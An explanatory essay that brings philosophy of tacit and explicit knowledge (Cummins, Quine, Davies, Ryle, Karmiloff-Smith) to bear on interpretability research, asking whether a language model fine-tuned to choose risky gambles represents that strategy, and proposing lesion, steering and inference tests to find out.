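# Implicit Policy and Explicit Self-Model in Trained Neural Networks

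## What does it mean to carry out a strategy without representing it?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. After training, it may follow a strategy, meaning a regularity in its behaviour that an observer can state as a rule or preference, such as "take the risky option". The network may do so without any separate representation of the strategy, in which case the strategy is an *implicit policy*. An *explicit self-model* is an internal representation of the strategy that the network treats as its own and can put to other uses. The distinction now matters in practice because language models, the networks behind chatbots, can sometimes describe strategies they learned from examples alone. Philosophers of mind debated it decades earlier, with a chess program as one of their cases.

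### A queen that comes out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the rival program's play, because an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. Although the program represented other things, nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early". In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asked what, then, the designer could have been describing.

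Cummins first set aside programs that construct the goal only at run time. Suppose a chess program has a general rule: in a certain kind of position, adopt the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece. If such positions tend to come up early, when that piece is the queen, the running program will regularly construct the goal "deploy the queen", though its author never typed it. This program does represent the goal. The puzzle concerns a program that never constructs it, and Cummins described three ways such a program could still bring its queen out early.

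The order in which a program does things can carry information, which Cummins called control-implicit. His simplest example is a fault-finding system for circuits that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, the power supply must be sound, so the system doesn't need to store that fact. A chess program might similarly consider its pieces from the lowest-rated upwards and look at the queen only when no lesser piece has an acceptable move. Its author may have meant this order to hold the queen back. But if the routine that scores moves rewards aggression, which suits the later stages of a game, few opening moves by lesser pieces will score well enough, and the program will turn to the queen much too soon.

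The environment can also hold part of the information. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon" lead to a particular house without stating its address, and the only way to work out the address from them is to follow them on the ground or on a good map. Similarly, a chess program might have weak tactics for seizing the centre of the board, which good opponents would frustrate in similar ways from game to game until only a queen move could protect the program's knights. Early queen deployment would then be domain-implicit, because it would arise from the tactics together with the opponents' usual replies. Cummins observed that in this case the goal of drawing the queen out is really the opponent's. Against people who played differently, the same program might not move its queen early.

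Finally, the program may contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and execute it without ever holding it as data. Although the programmer believed in that rule, on Cummins's view the program has only a disposition to act on it, much as a rubber band has a disposition to stretch when pulled.

### Executing a rule and reasoning from it

Unlike a rubber band, a chess program represents a great deal. It records where the pieces stand and that the game is at an early stage, uses these records as premises, and updates them when the board changes. But Cummins argues that the queen rule is not among those records. The program cannot combine "I bring my queen out early" with "strong opponents punish an early queen" and conclude that it should stop, because it has no access to the first statement. Nor can it weigh evidence against the rule. For Cummins, something counts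 as knowledge or belief only if it is available as a premise and open to evidence.

He illustrated a related contrast with a system that repairs appliances. A novice may believe that an unplugged appliance won't start, and infer that checking the plug is wise. An expert skips the inference and checks the plug whenever an appliance won't start. The expert is faster and makes different mistakes. But a rule that a system only executes serves the one purpose it was made for, while the novice can also use the belief to explain to a customer why the toaster is dead or to make sure that a machine won't start while someone cleans it.

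Cummins argued that the file storing a chess program is data for the interpreter, the separate software that runs the program, and not for the program itself. The rule's presence in the file therefore doesn't mean that the chess program represents it. Engineers could build the same program directly into circuitry, and it would play the same moves without a file. The same reasoning applies to neural networks. A computer has to read the numbers that define a network in order to run it, but this doesn't give the network a description of what those numbers make it do.

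Some philosophers would still use the word "representation" here. Dennett distinguished explicit representations, which a system stores and uses, from implicit ones, which follow logically from the explicit ones, and tacit ones, which lie in how the system is built. A pocket calculator, in his example, has tacit representations because it adds correctly without looking up any rule of arithmetic. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) defends the label on the grounds that the circuitry carries information about how to add and has the function of carrying it, which is enough for representation on one standard account. Cummins would resist the label, but he and Spitzer agree that the calculator does not consult its circuitry to find out how to add. The calculator also cannot use its circuitry to report or reconsider its own method, which is the ability at issue when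 a network describes its strategy. In what follows, an *explicit representation* is an internal state that stands for something and is available to processes other than the one it first served.

### The parts of a network, and the tools for changing them

Studying a trained network requires different tools from studying a chess program, because the network has only numbers rather than instructions that a person can read. One example comes from *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (2025), which includes a prompt that offers a language model a choice between a 5% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing (option A) and a certain $5 (option B). Both are worth $5 on average, so a consistent preference between them is evidence of the model's attitude to risk more than of its arithmetic.

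A model's *policy* is the mapping from situations to actions that it carries out. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), which the model picks according to probabilities it computes. "Take the risky option" is a strategy within that policy if the model regularly answers "A" here and picks the risky option in other gambles.

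A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed during ordinary use. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from each input. A lasting disposition to gamble must therefore be in the weights, whereas any state that marks option A as the risky one is in the activations and depends on the prompt.

A network computes in *layers*, successive stages that each take in the activations from the previous stage and pass on a modified version. Early layers of the gambling model might register the figures and percentages, and later ones might compare the options and select a letter. Researchers have to check case by case whether the work divides this neatly.

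*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to shift its weights towards a desired behaviour. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on various invented scenarios, each with a risky and a safe choice. One version of the training always rewarded the risky choice and another the safe one, without labels showing which choice was which. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when Betley and colleagues asked a model with this kind of training to describe its predisposition towards lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking".

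A *LoRA adapter* reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the new weights as *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*, where *W* is a layer's original table of weights, *A* and *B* are thin tables of trainable numbers, *r* (the rank) sets how thin they are, and α scales their effect. The layer multiplies its input by this sum instead of by *W* alone. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers and a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,000. In the gambling model, the adapter also keeps everything that training added in one small place, where researchers can study it or switch it off.

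A *steering vector* changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. It is a fixed list of numbers, representing a direction in activation space, that researchers add to a layer's activations while the model runs. They can obtain one for the gambling model by recording how the adapter changes a layer's output over a stretch of text and taking the main direction of that change. They then add this vector to the original model's activations and check whether that model also starts choosing option A.

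*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another to see what changes. For example, one could give the $100 gamble to both the original model and the fine-tuned one, then copy one layer's activations from the original into the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model switches to the certain $5, something at that layer mattered for its risky choice.

Researchers can also study a model's activations without changing them by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as which option is riskier, from those activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

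Cummins's cases have counterparts in trained networks. Suppose that in every training example the risky option also had the largest dollar figure. A network could then learn to pick the largest figure and would appear to seek risk, although nothing in it concerned risk. Its "risk-seeking" would be domain-implicit, because it would depend partly on how people had written the gambles. A choice between a daring career and a steady one, with no sums of money in it, might distinguish this network from one that responds to risk. Alternatively, the network might have learned something that does concern risk but be able to use it only to make choices.

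### Does every behaviour have a matching feature?

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, has mostly looked for *features*. The word covers both the internal pattern itself, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the vehicle, and what the pattern is about, which it calls the content. In the gambling model, a certain direction in the activations would be a vehicle, and riskiness might be its content. The popular linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as such directions. A network can fit in more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

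In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith argued that researchers were relying on the linear representation hypothesis more than the evidence justified. He distinguished a weak version from a strong one, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) adopts his distinction. The weak version holds that networks represent some features as directions, and many examples support it. The strong version holds that networks represent all their features this way, and it has counterexamples. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some of them place numbers along a spiral when they add.

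These counterexamples, however, concern only the format of a representation, since a circle of weekdays is as explicit as a straight line. Smith, drawing on Dennett, had a more radical doubt about whether a capacity needs a matching representation in any format. A chess player might decide how a knight can move by consulting a stored rule, but applying that rule is itself a skill. If every skill required another stored rule, the regress would never end, so at some point the system must act without consulting one. Smith's own example was a chess machine that finds its moves by searching a large tree of possible continuations. The machine in some sense knows that one move is better than another, but the reason lies in the whole search, and there may be no single place where it can be read.

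Smith developed the point with Eleni Angelou in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025). They call it a "simple correspondence" when one internal variable matches a mental state that people attribute to a model, and they list other ways the two might relate. The state might break down into several simpler ones that do have matching variables. The network might represent the same thing in several overlapping forms. Or the state might emerge from the activity of the whole network, as moving shapes called gliders emerge in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules. In that last case, looking for the part responsible would be like the mistake of Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the University is.

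Some readers of the essay disagreed. One pointed out that simple correspondences do exist. Researchers have found a direction that reliably makes models refuse requests, and there is evidence that models store certain facts, such as the capital of France, in places that researchers can identify and edit. The same reader argued that even a very tangled capacity has some implementation, so tracing it to one half of a network is still progress, and that this work need not wait for a general theory of how mental descriptions relate to mechanisms. Smith conceded most of this, but he objected to the assumption that every state of interest must have a matching variable. He noted that claiming such variables exist for some facts is very different from claiming they exist for all of them.

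Smith's argument means we cannot assume that a network represents a strategy it carries out, but it does not show that any particular strategy lacks a representation, and absence is hard to establish. Lee and colleagues recall a network trained on the board game Othello. Probes that looked for black and white discs in its activations were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes that looked for "my" discs and "your" discs reached 99% in a middle layer. The network represented the board in different terms from those the first probes used. Steering can fail for a similar reason. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality and concluded that steering becomes unreliable where a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. A steering vector that has no effect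 on the gambling model would therefore not prove that the model does not represent risk.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network need not use a feature just because people can describe it well in words. They cite work on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many candidate features. Autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers who make a claim about a representation to specify one model, one location, one feature and one set of inputs, and to state whether the information is merely present or the network's output depends on it. Stated this specifically, Smith's worry is a question that experiments can answer one strategy at a time.

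Four explanations fit the model's preference for a 5% chance of $100 over a certain $5. Its choices may merely match the rule "take the risky option", for example because several unrelated habits happen to favour gambles. It may have tacit knowledge of the rule in Martin Davies's sense, meaning that one internal state causes all the risky choices, whether or not the model can state the rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) places this kind of knowledge between mere conformity and explicit knowledge. The model may instead have a representation of risk-taking that it also uses to predict what a reckless investor would do or to write a story about one. Or it may apply that representation to itself, so that it can report "I take risks" and reason from it.

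## When does a system tacitly know a rule, and not merely behave as if it did?

A model whose behavior only matches the rule "take the risky option" may answer every gamble as a model that tacitly knows the rule would. Linguists faced this problem first. Noam Chomsky held that native speakers unconsciously know the rules of their language and that this knowledge guides their speech, although most of them could not state the rules. His critics asked what makes it true that a speaker follows one set of rules rather than another that would produce the same sentences.

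### Fitting and guiding

The best-known version of the challenge comes from Quine's *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). Quine imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen, that allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Danish boys at one school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another school learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike.

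In Quine's terms, a rule *fits* behaviour if it describes the behaviour truly, and *guides* behaviour if it is among the causes. Quine thought a rule could guide people only if they knew it and could state it. Both grammars therefore fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only half of them. Both also fit the behaviour of native English speakers but guide none of them, apart from some remnants of schoolwork.

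Chomsky's view requires that a rule can guide people who can't state it. Quine agreed that speakers must have picked up some unconscious habit of building sentences from parts, since they can produce endlessly many. But he doubted that they unconsciously favour one grammar over another that produces the same sentences. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while its rival divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is right would not help, because the linguists asking don't yet know what would make an answer correct. Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either, because a linguist could adopt the only manageable grammar for that reason alone, without claiming anything about what is in anyone's head.

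Quine left the claim open but asked for a test of it. He said the test would have to involve something observable besides judgements about which sentences are well formed, such as a readiness to make some inferences and not others. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered these arguments, though King disagrees.

Some rival rules are easier to separate than Quine's grammars. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding describes a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its sorting may fit both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would tell the two rules apart, just as a choice between careers could show whether the gambling model responds to risk or to large dollar figures. But Quine's two grammars allow exactly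 the same sentences, so separating them takes some other kind of evidence than new sentences.

### The answer from causes

The philosopher Gareth Evans looked for evidence of tacit knowledge in the causes of behaviour. He imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates that combine into a hundred sentences. One speaker might understand the sentences using twenty states, one for each word. Another might have a hundred unconnected states, one for each sentence. Both would understand all hundred sentences. A theory that assigned a meaning to each word would fit both speakers, but it would describe the causes of understanding only in the first.

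Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, summarises a dispositional view of tacit knowledge. On this view, the basic principles of a theory of meaning describe speakers' dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and the theory's correct form depends on how the underlying states, presumably brain states, cause those beliefs. Wright objected to this view, and Martin Davies defended it. Davies required the causes inside the speaker to mirror the derivations in the theory. If the theory uses one principle to derive the meanings of ten sentences, one state in the speaker should help produce the understanding of all ten. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends this "mirror constraint" and argues that Wright's own alternative presupposes it.

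Davies later gave a simpler example, about reading aloud, in his encyclopedia entry *Knowledge (Explicit, Implicit and Tacit)* (2015). It has 125 three-letter strings, with five possible letters in each position. Fifteen rules fix their pronunciation. Each rule links a letter in one position to a sound, and so covers 25 strings. If "bat" is one of the strings, it falls under three rules, and the rule for an initial "b" also covers 24 other strings.

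Two systems can pronounce all 125 strings. Syst has a separate component for each of the fifteen rules and combines the three sounds a string requires. List has a separate entry for each string, containing its complete pronunciation, and looks up the one it needs. Someone who only heard them read could not tell them apart, and the fifteen rules describe List's pronunciations as well as Syst's.

Damage would reveal whether a system has a single component for a rule. If Syst loses its component for an initial "b", it can no longer pronounce the 25 strings that begin with "b". If List loses the entry for "bat", it loses only "bat". If worse damage removed 25 entries from List at random, the chance that they would be exactly the 25 beginning with "b" is about one in 10²⁶. An alphabetical List is harder to tell apart from Syst, because a single tear could remove all the "b" strings. But the strings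 that end in "t" would be scattered across its pages, so no single tear would remove just those.

Forgetting and revision follow the same pattern. Syst forgets strings in blocks of 25, while List forgets them one at a time. Suppose someone corrects both systems on the word "bat", which should now begin with a "v" sound. If Syst responds by changing its rule, it will also begin 24 other strings differently, although nobody corrected it on those. List will change only its pronunciation of "bat".

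One of Davies's two systems has rules and the other has none. But Quine's grammars were both systems of rules, so a third system, called Pairs here, makes a closer comparison. Pairs stores one pronunciation for each of the 25 possible openings, such as "ba", and one for each of the five final letters. Like Davies's two systems, it pronounces all 125 strings correctly.

| | Syst | Pairs | List |
|---|---|---|---|
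| Items stored | 15 | 30 | 125 |
| Strings affected by the loss of one item | 25 | 5 for an opening, 25 for a final letter | 1 |
| Fewest strings from which it could learn everything | 5 | 25 | 125 |

The last row assumes that each system already divides strings in its own way. Five well-chosen strings can then provide Syst with an example of every letter in every position, whereas Pairs needs an example of each of its 25 openings.

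Syst and Pairs are like the two English grammars. Each set of rules fits the behavior of both systems, and damage shows which set describes the causes in each. This largely meets Quine's demand, since reactions to injury and correction are as observable as reactions to sentences. But damage only shows which cases share a cause, not how to word what they share. "Take the risky option" and "avoid the safe option" prescribe the same choice whenever one option is risky and the other is safe, so a single state behind all of those choices would count equally as tacit knowledge of either rule.

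### A lesion test for the gambling model

Researchers can imitate a neurological lesion, which is an area of damage, by disabling one component of a network. According to Budding, if one component underlies every case of a certain type, interfering with it changes the output for all of them, but if the network has memorised the cases one by one, the interference affects only some of them.

For the gambling model, the test would begin with varied choices between a risky and a safe option. Some would concern money and others careers, medical treatments or mountain routes. The risky option would sometimes come first and sometimes second, and would not always contain the largest number. Researchers would keep the choices on which the fine-tuned model takes the risk and the original model does not, because training changed the model's answers to those.

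They would then search for a candidate component using the money gambles alone, for example by activation patching, disable whatever they found, and test the model on the choices left out of the search. If the model now turns down the daring career and the dangerous route, as the original model did, then one component was helping to cause risky choices of very different kinds. If only the money gambles change, the model probably had separate habits for money and for the other choices.

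The test also needs questions that have nothing to do with risk, such as sums or a choice between a red shirt and a blue one. Every answer passes through the parts of the network that produce the letters "A" and "B". Disabling those parts would disrupt all the gambles at once whether or not the network used a single rule for them, just as a broken loudspeaker would silence both Syst and List. Disabling the component that is supposed to embody the rule should affect risky choices but not the answers to unrelated questions.

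For similar reasons, switching off the whole LoRA adapter would show little. If the risky choices disappear, the adapter caused them, but they need not share a single cause within it. Erasing List's entire list would also remove all 125 strings. Using an adapter of rank 1 on a single layer would not settle the matter either. When the layer receives an input *x*, such an adapter adds α(*a*·*x*)*b* to the output, where *b* is a fixed direction and *a*·*x* is a single number that depends on the input. Everything that training changed passes through that number, so the risky choices share a cause at that point because the researchers built the adapter that way, whatever the model learned. Researchers would still need to test whether the number is higher for risky options in particular, and whether the later layers respond to *b* through one process or several unrelated ones.

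A negative result would be hard to interpret, because networks often have several components with similar functions. If researchers disable one component and a second takes over, the network will keep making the risky choices, even though each component can produce all of them.

Revision is an easier test because it doesn't require looking inside the model. Researchers could train the gambling model on a few cautious career choices and see whether it also becomes cautious with money. If a single cause underlies both kinds of choice, it should. But the new training might instead add a general habit of caution that overrides many separate older habits, so caution in both areas would be weaker evidence of a single cause than a successful lesion.

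### Why Davies thought that networks fail the test

Davies doubted that typical neural networks could have tacit knowledge. He set three conditions for such knowledge in a 1990 paper on knowledge of rules in neural networks, and Budding adopts them as her starting point.

*Semantic description* requires the system's inputs and outputs to stand for something, as letters and sounds do. *Causal systematicity* requires that where several input-output pairs share a pattern, some mechanism operates as "a causal common factor" in producing them all. This is the condition that Syst meets and List fails. *Syntactic structure* requires inputs that belong together to share a physical property that sends them to the right mechanism. ("Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar.) In Syst, "bat" shares the written mark "b" with every other string that begins with that letter.

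Davies thought that networks with distributed representations failed the third condition. Such a network represents a word by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs somewhat from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". Because the occurrences of a word have no property common to them all, nothing guarantees that they all engage the same mechanism, so Davies saw no basis for causal systematicity. He thought a description of such a network in terms of tacit rules would be at best approximately true.

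One problem with this standard is that it puts trained networks in the same class as look-up tables. In 1989 the psychologists Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland described a network that learned to read English words aloud. They thought that rules captured English spelling badly and considered their model's lack of rules a strength. Yet readers usually show that they have learned how spelling relates to sound by pronouncing made-up words, and networks can generalise to new words to some degree. A look-up table cannot, because it has no entry for a new word. A theory of tacit knowledge that treats the two alike leaves out something important about how the network works.

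It would be more natural to treat causal systematicity as a matter of degree. A component might contribute strongly to 22 of the 25 strings that begin with "b", weakly to the other three, and slightly to a few that begin with "p". The rule for "b" would describe that component imperfectly, but far better than it describes anything in List. Davies's remark about approximate truth supports this view, and a lesion test on a real network is very unlikely to show a cleaner pattern than the one in this example.

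### Budding's case for language models

Budding keeps the first two conditions and relaxes the third. Language models easily satisfy semantic description, since their inputs and outputs are words. For the third condition, she requires only that the model place inputs with similar meanings close together in the space of its activations, so that it can process them through the same mechanism. The inputs need not share exactly the same property. Modern language models meet this requirement by turning each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for words with similar meanings.

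This relaxation is sensible, but closeness only makes a shared mechanism possible, and other evidence is needed to show that one exists. Suppose List pronounced an unfamiliar string by copying the pronunciation of the most similar string among its entries. It would treat similar inputs similarly, but it would still have 125 separate entries with no common cause behind any 25 of them.

The coffee example also needs an adjustment for these models. In a standard language model, the first layer gives the word "coffee" the same numbers wherever it appears, and later layers mix in the context. Two sentences that share a word therefore start out with the kind of common property that Davies required, but sentences that share only a theme, such as a bet on a horse and a leap from a cliff, do not. Davies's worry applies most strongly to strategies like risk-taking, which depend on shared themes.

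Budding accepts that it is hard to confirm directly whether similar inputs follow the same path through a model, and she relies on experiments in which researchers edited facts inside one. She also uses them to support causal systematicity, so most of her case that language models actually have tacit knowledge, rather than just being able to have it, depends on these experiments.

### What the edited facts show

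The main experiment, by Meng and colleagues in 2022, had two stages. In the first, *causal tracing*, they looked for where a model stores a fact. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupted its activations until it no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations a piece at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Those that did included activations in middle-layer blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Budding explains that Meng and colleagues took these blocks to store facts by name, so that "Space Needle" retrieves what the model has learned about the building.

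In the second stage, they edited individual facts stored in the model. They calculated a new value that would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, and altered the weights of one MLP block to store it. The edited model gave the new answer to most rewordings of the original prompt, and most of the unrelated facts they tested stayed the same. An edit could also affect more than rewordings. After one that moved the tower to Berlin, the model described a walk to it that passed the Brandenburg Gate.

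Budding compares the edit to interfering with a common cause. Changing the rule for an initial "b" alters all 25 strings that begin with it and no others. Similarly, the edit altered many statements about the Eiffel Tower and few about anything else. She calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, noting that the figures fell short of 100% and that GPT-J was an early model.

"Preliminary" is the better word because Meng and colleagues inserted a new fact, whereas the test that separates Syst from List removes an old rule. Suppose someone taped a note to the cover of List that read, "If the string begins with b, start with a v sound, regardless of the entry." The pronunciations of all 25 strings beginning with b would change, and the other hundred would stay the same. List would pass the editing test with its 125 entries intact. The common cause of the new pronunciations would be the note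 the editor added. An edit to a language model might likewise override a fact that the model had stored in many places.

When Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, they found that edits in other locations succeeded about as well as edits in the locations that causal tracing had identified. An edit's success is therefore weak evidence of where the fact was stored beforehand. Budding reports this finding and concludes that tracing may not reliably locate common causes. She adds that a fact may be spread over several layers, some of which duplicate the work of others. The result seems to weaken her argument a little more than she acknowledges, because the success of the edits was her main evidence that the traced locations were common causes.

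Causal tracing is closer to a lesion test, since it examines states that the model already had. But to establish a common cause, researchers would have to show that the same states matter across many wordings, and that removing those states eliminates the answers to all of them while leaving other answers intact. Further experiments could fill these gaps in the evidence, and none of the results count against tacit knowledge of facts.

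Extending the finding about facts to strategies requires a further step. Every rewording of the Eiffel Tower prompt contains the name "Eiffel Tower", and Meng and colleagues made their edit at the last word of that name. The shared name gave the model an easy way to retrieve the same stored fact for every rewording. Risky choices need not share any word, so the gambling model's choices could have a common cause only if the model first detected something that a lottery ticket and a daring career have in common. Finding a shared state for facts is some reason to expect one for strategies, but only tests on the gambling model can show whether one state causes its choices.

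### What tacit knowledge leaves out

A gambling model that passed the lesion test would have tacit knowledge of its rule, but it might not use that knowledge for anything except gambling. Syst can apply its rule for an initial "b" 25 times without being able to teach the rule to a beginner, and Davies's conditions don't require it to do more. Evans thought tacit knowledge differed from belief in this respect, because a belief can serve many different projects.

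The common cause need not represent the rule. Budding follows Davies in allowing that it might have no meaning anyone could put into words. She also considers a case where researchers find the component and can say exactly which rule it carries out. She suggests that the knowledge would then be explicit in one sense, because people could in principle describe and interpret it. But the network itself would not have that description.

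Tacit knowledge does not involve any reference to the self, either. Syst's rules are about letters and sounds, not about Syst. Similarly, a state that makes the gambling model choose the risky option may concern only the options. Such a model could pass every lesion test and still describe itself as cautious when asked about its attitude to risk. A correct description of a system's behaviour would not prove tacit knowledge either. All fifteen pronunciation rules, printed on List's cover, would describe its behaviour perfectly even though List uses none of them.

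## What would make a network's knowledge of its own strategy explicit?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a gambling model must be able to do with the rule "take the risky option", besides act on it, before its knowledge of that rule counts as explicit. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that skilled action cannot always involve consulting a rule first, which counts against requiring the model to consult its rule before each choice.

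### Does skill require consulting a rule?

Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then following it. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player may recall a sound rule, such as castling early, in a position where following it loses the game. If intelligent action always required considering a rule, choosing the right rule would require a second rule about when rules apply, and so on without end. Ryle concluded from this regress that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing facts about how to do it. The same regress is behind Lewis Smith's doubt that every capacity of a network has a matching feature.

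Intellectualists hold that knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who defended this view in *Knowing How* (2001), replied that the regress starts only if using a piece of knowledge requires a separate, deliberate act of considering it, which it often doesn't. In an example they took from Carl Ginet, someone who turns a doorknob to leave a room uses the knowledge that turning it will open the door, without first considering that fact. On their account, a cyclist knows of a certain way of moving that it is a way to ride a bicycle, but she grasps this fact in a practical form that she may be unable to put into words.

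The classical computational theory of mind treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols. According to *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005), its defenders Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that a mind must explicitly represent everything it computes with, but that some of the rules it follows are wired in, which stops the regress.

All three positions leave open whether the gambling model has self-knowledge. If Ryle was right, its skill at finding risky options is not factual knowledge. If the intellectualists are right, the skill may involve knowing a fact in a form the model cannot report. Reliably choosing risky options therefore cannot show that the model has a description of what it does. Evidence of such a description has to come from something else the model can do.

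### Stating, inferring, retrieving, spelling out

Michael Dummett, who like Quine was writing about speakers' knowledge of their language, counted knowledge as explicit if the knower can state it in answer to suitable questions. One could test the gambling model this way by asking about its attitude to risk and seeing whether it answers "I prefer risky options". But a language model can produce this sentence for many reasons. Its training may have included the sentence, or the prompt may contain its earlier choices, from which any reader could work out the answer. Dummett wanted the statement to express something the speaker already knew, and the answer alone does not show that it does.

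Stephen Stich proposed a different test in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). Beliefs combine to produce new beliefs, whereas the states that process grammar are largely isolated from this kind of inference. Suppose a speaker's language system uses a certain rule, and she comes to believe that if this rule holds, Chomsky is badly mistaken. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, even though her own language system uses the rule. Cummins's requirement that knowledge be available as a premise is very similar.

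A researcher could tell the gambling model that a bank bars advisers who favour risky options from managing pensions, then ask whether the bank would let the model manage them. To answer "no" for the right reason, the model has to combine the bank's policy with its own strategy. Asking about a second bank that bars cautious advisers would identify a model that merely tends to answer "no", and the original model, before fine-tuning, would provide a baseline. The model could pass without writing "I take risks", but it might also pass by writing that sentence first and then reasoning from it. To test whether the strategy is available without being put into words, researchers would have to ask for an immediate answer.

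David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, measured explicitness by the computation needed to recover a piece of information. "12" gives a number more explicitly than "the square root of 144", at least to someone who has to work out the root. By this measure, a gambling model that immediately answers "risk-seeking" knows its strategy more explicitly than one that must work through twenty hypothetical gambles and count its choices. Dummett's test would not distinguish them, since both end up with the right answer. The amount of computation also depends on who is recovering the information. Information that a researcher's probe can extract in a single step may be explicit for the researcher but not for the model.

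According to Steiner, Kirsh began by asking what makes written words seem explicit. They have a definite location, they keep their meaning when moved, that meaning is determinate, and a reader has immediate access to it. A network that stores many things in the same weights has no clear equivalent of the first three properties, so the philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin judged explicitness by availability. For Clark, availability depends on how easily a system can use the information and in how many ways.

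Steiner objects that this confuses a representation with what a system can do with it. A state deep in the visual system may be distinct, active and effective although only one process uses it, and he sees no reason to deny that it represents something explicitly. He also objects that Clark and Clapin count knowledge lying unused in the weights as explicit, which blurs the difference between information a system could use and information it is using. By his definition, a system explicitly represents something when a distinct structure whose function is to carry that content is active. The structure may be spread across the network and share parts with other structures. An active state that marks option A as risky would qualify even if the network used it only to choose between options, but a preference for risk stored in weights that also store other things would not. *Explicitness with psychological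 ground* (1998) takes a middle position, setting a structural requirement but also allowing degrees of explicitness.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Steiner distinguishes what a system explicitly represents from what it explicitly knows, and he allows that ease of access may matter for knowledge. A self-model is supposed to be something the network can use, so the standard for explicit self-knowledge has to include availability, whatever standard one adopts for the visual system.

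The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner asked how much of a situation a representation makes explicit. *The Many Problems of Representation* illustrates their view with the dance bees use to guide one another to nectar. The dance varies with the nectar's direction and distance, and represents both explicitly. Nothing in the dance stands for the nectar itself, so that part of the meaning is implicit. Similarly, a person who glimpses the word "butter" very briefly may represent butter without representing that the word in front of them has this meaning. The thought "the word in front of me is 'butter'" makes more explicit, and "I see that the word in front of me is 'butter'" adds the person and the seeing. In *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, Dienes and Perner connect the fullest explicitness with consciousness, using a theory that a mental state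 is conscious when its owner has a thought about being in it. Their scale of explicitness is useful for networks even to someone who rejects that theory.

On this scale, the gambling model might have a state that registers only riskiness, like the glimpse of "butter". A fuller state would represent that option A is the risky one. Either state might push the model towards option A without representing a preference for it. To represent the preference as its own, the model would need a state that amounts to "I prefer the risky option". A model that only makes its own choices may not need the "I", just as the bees need no sign for nectar. The "I" becomes useful once the model also predicts people's choices, because it must then distinguish its own preference from a reckless investor's.

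### How children come to know what they can do

None of these tests explains how knowledge that serves one task could become available to others. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed that children first master a task and then form new representations of what they have mastered. In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994), she called this *representational redescription*, the process by which information in a system gradually becomes knowledge to that system.

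In one of Karmiloff-Smith's early studies, children balanced wooden blocks on a thin metal bar. Some blocks were heavier at one end, sometimes because of a hidden weight. *Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivism* (Thomas and Johnson, 2025) recounts that four- and five-year-olds eventually succeeded by feel, sliding each block along until it stayed up. Six- and seven-year-olds made more errors. They believed that things balance at their middle and kept starting there. Eight- and nine-year-olds stopped to consider the weight first, and some explained that a block can be heavier on one side. The youngest and oldest children could balance the blocks, but only the oldest could discuss how they did it.

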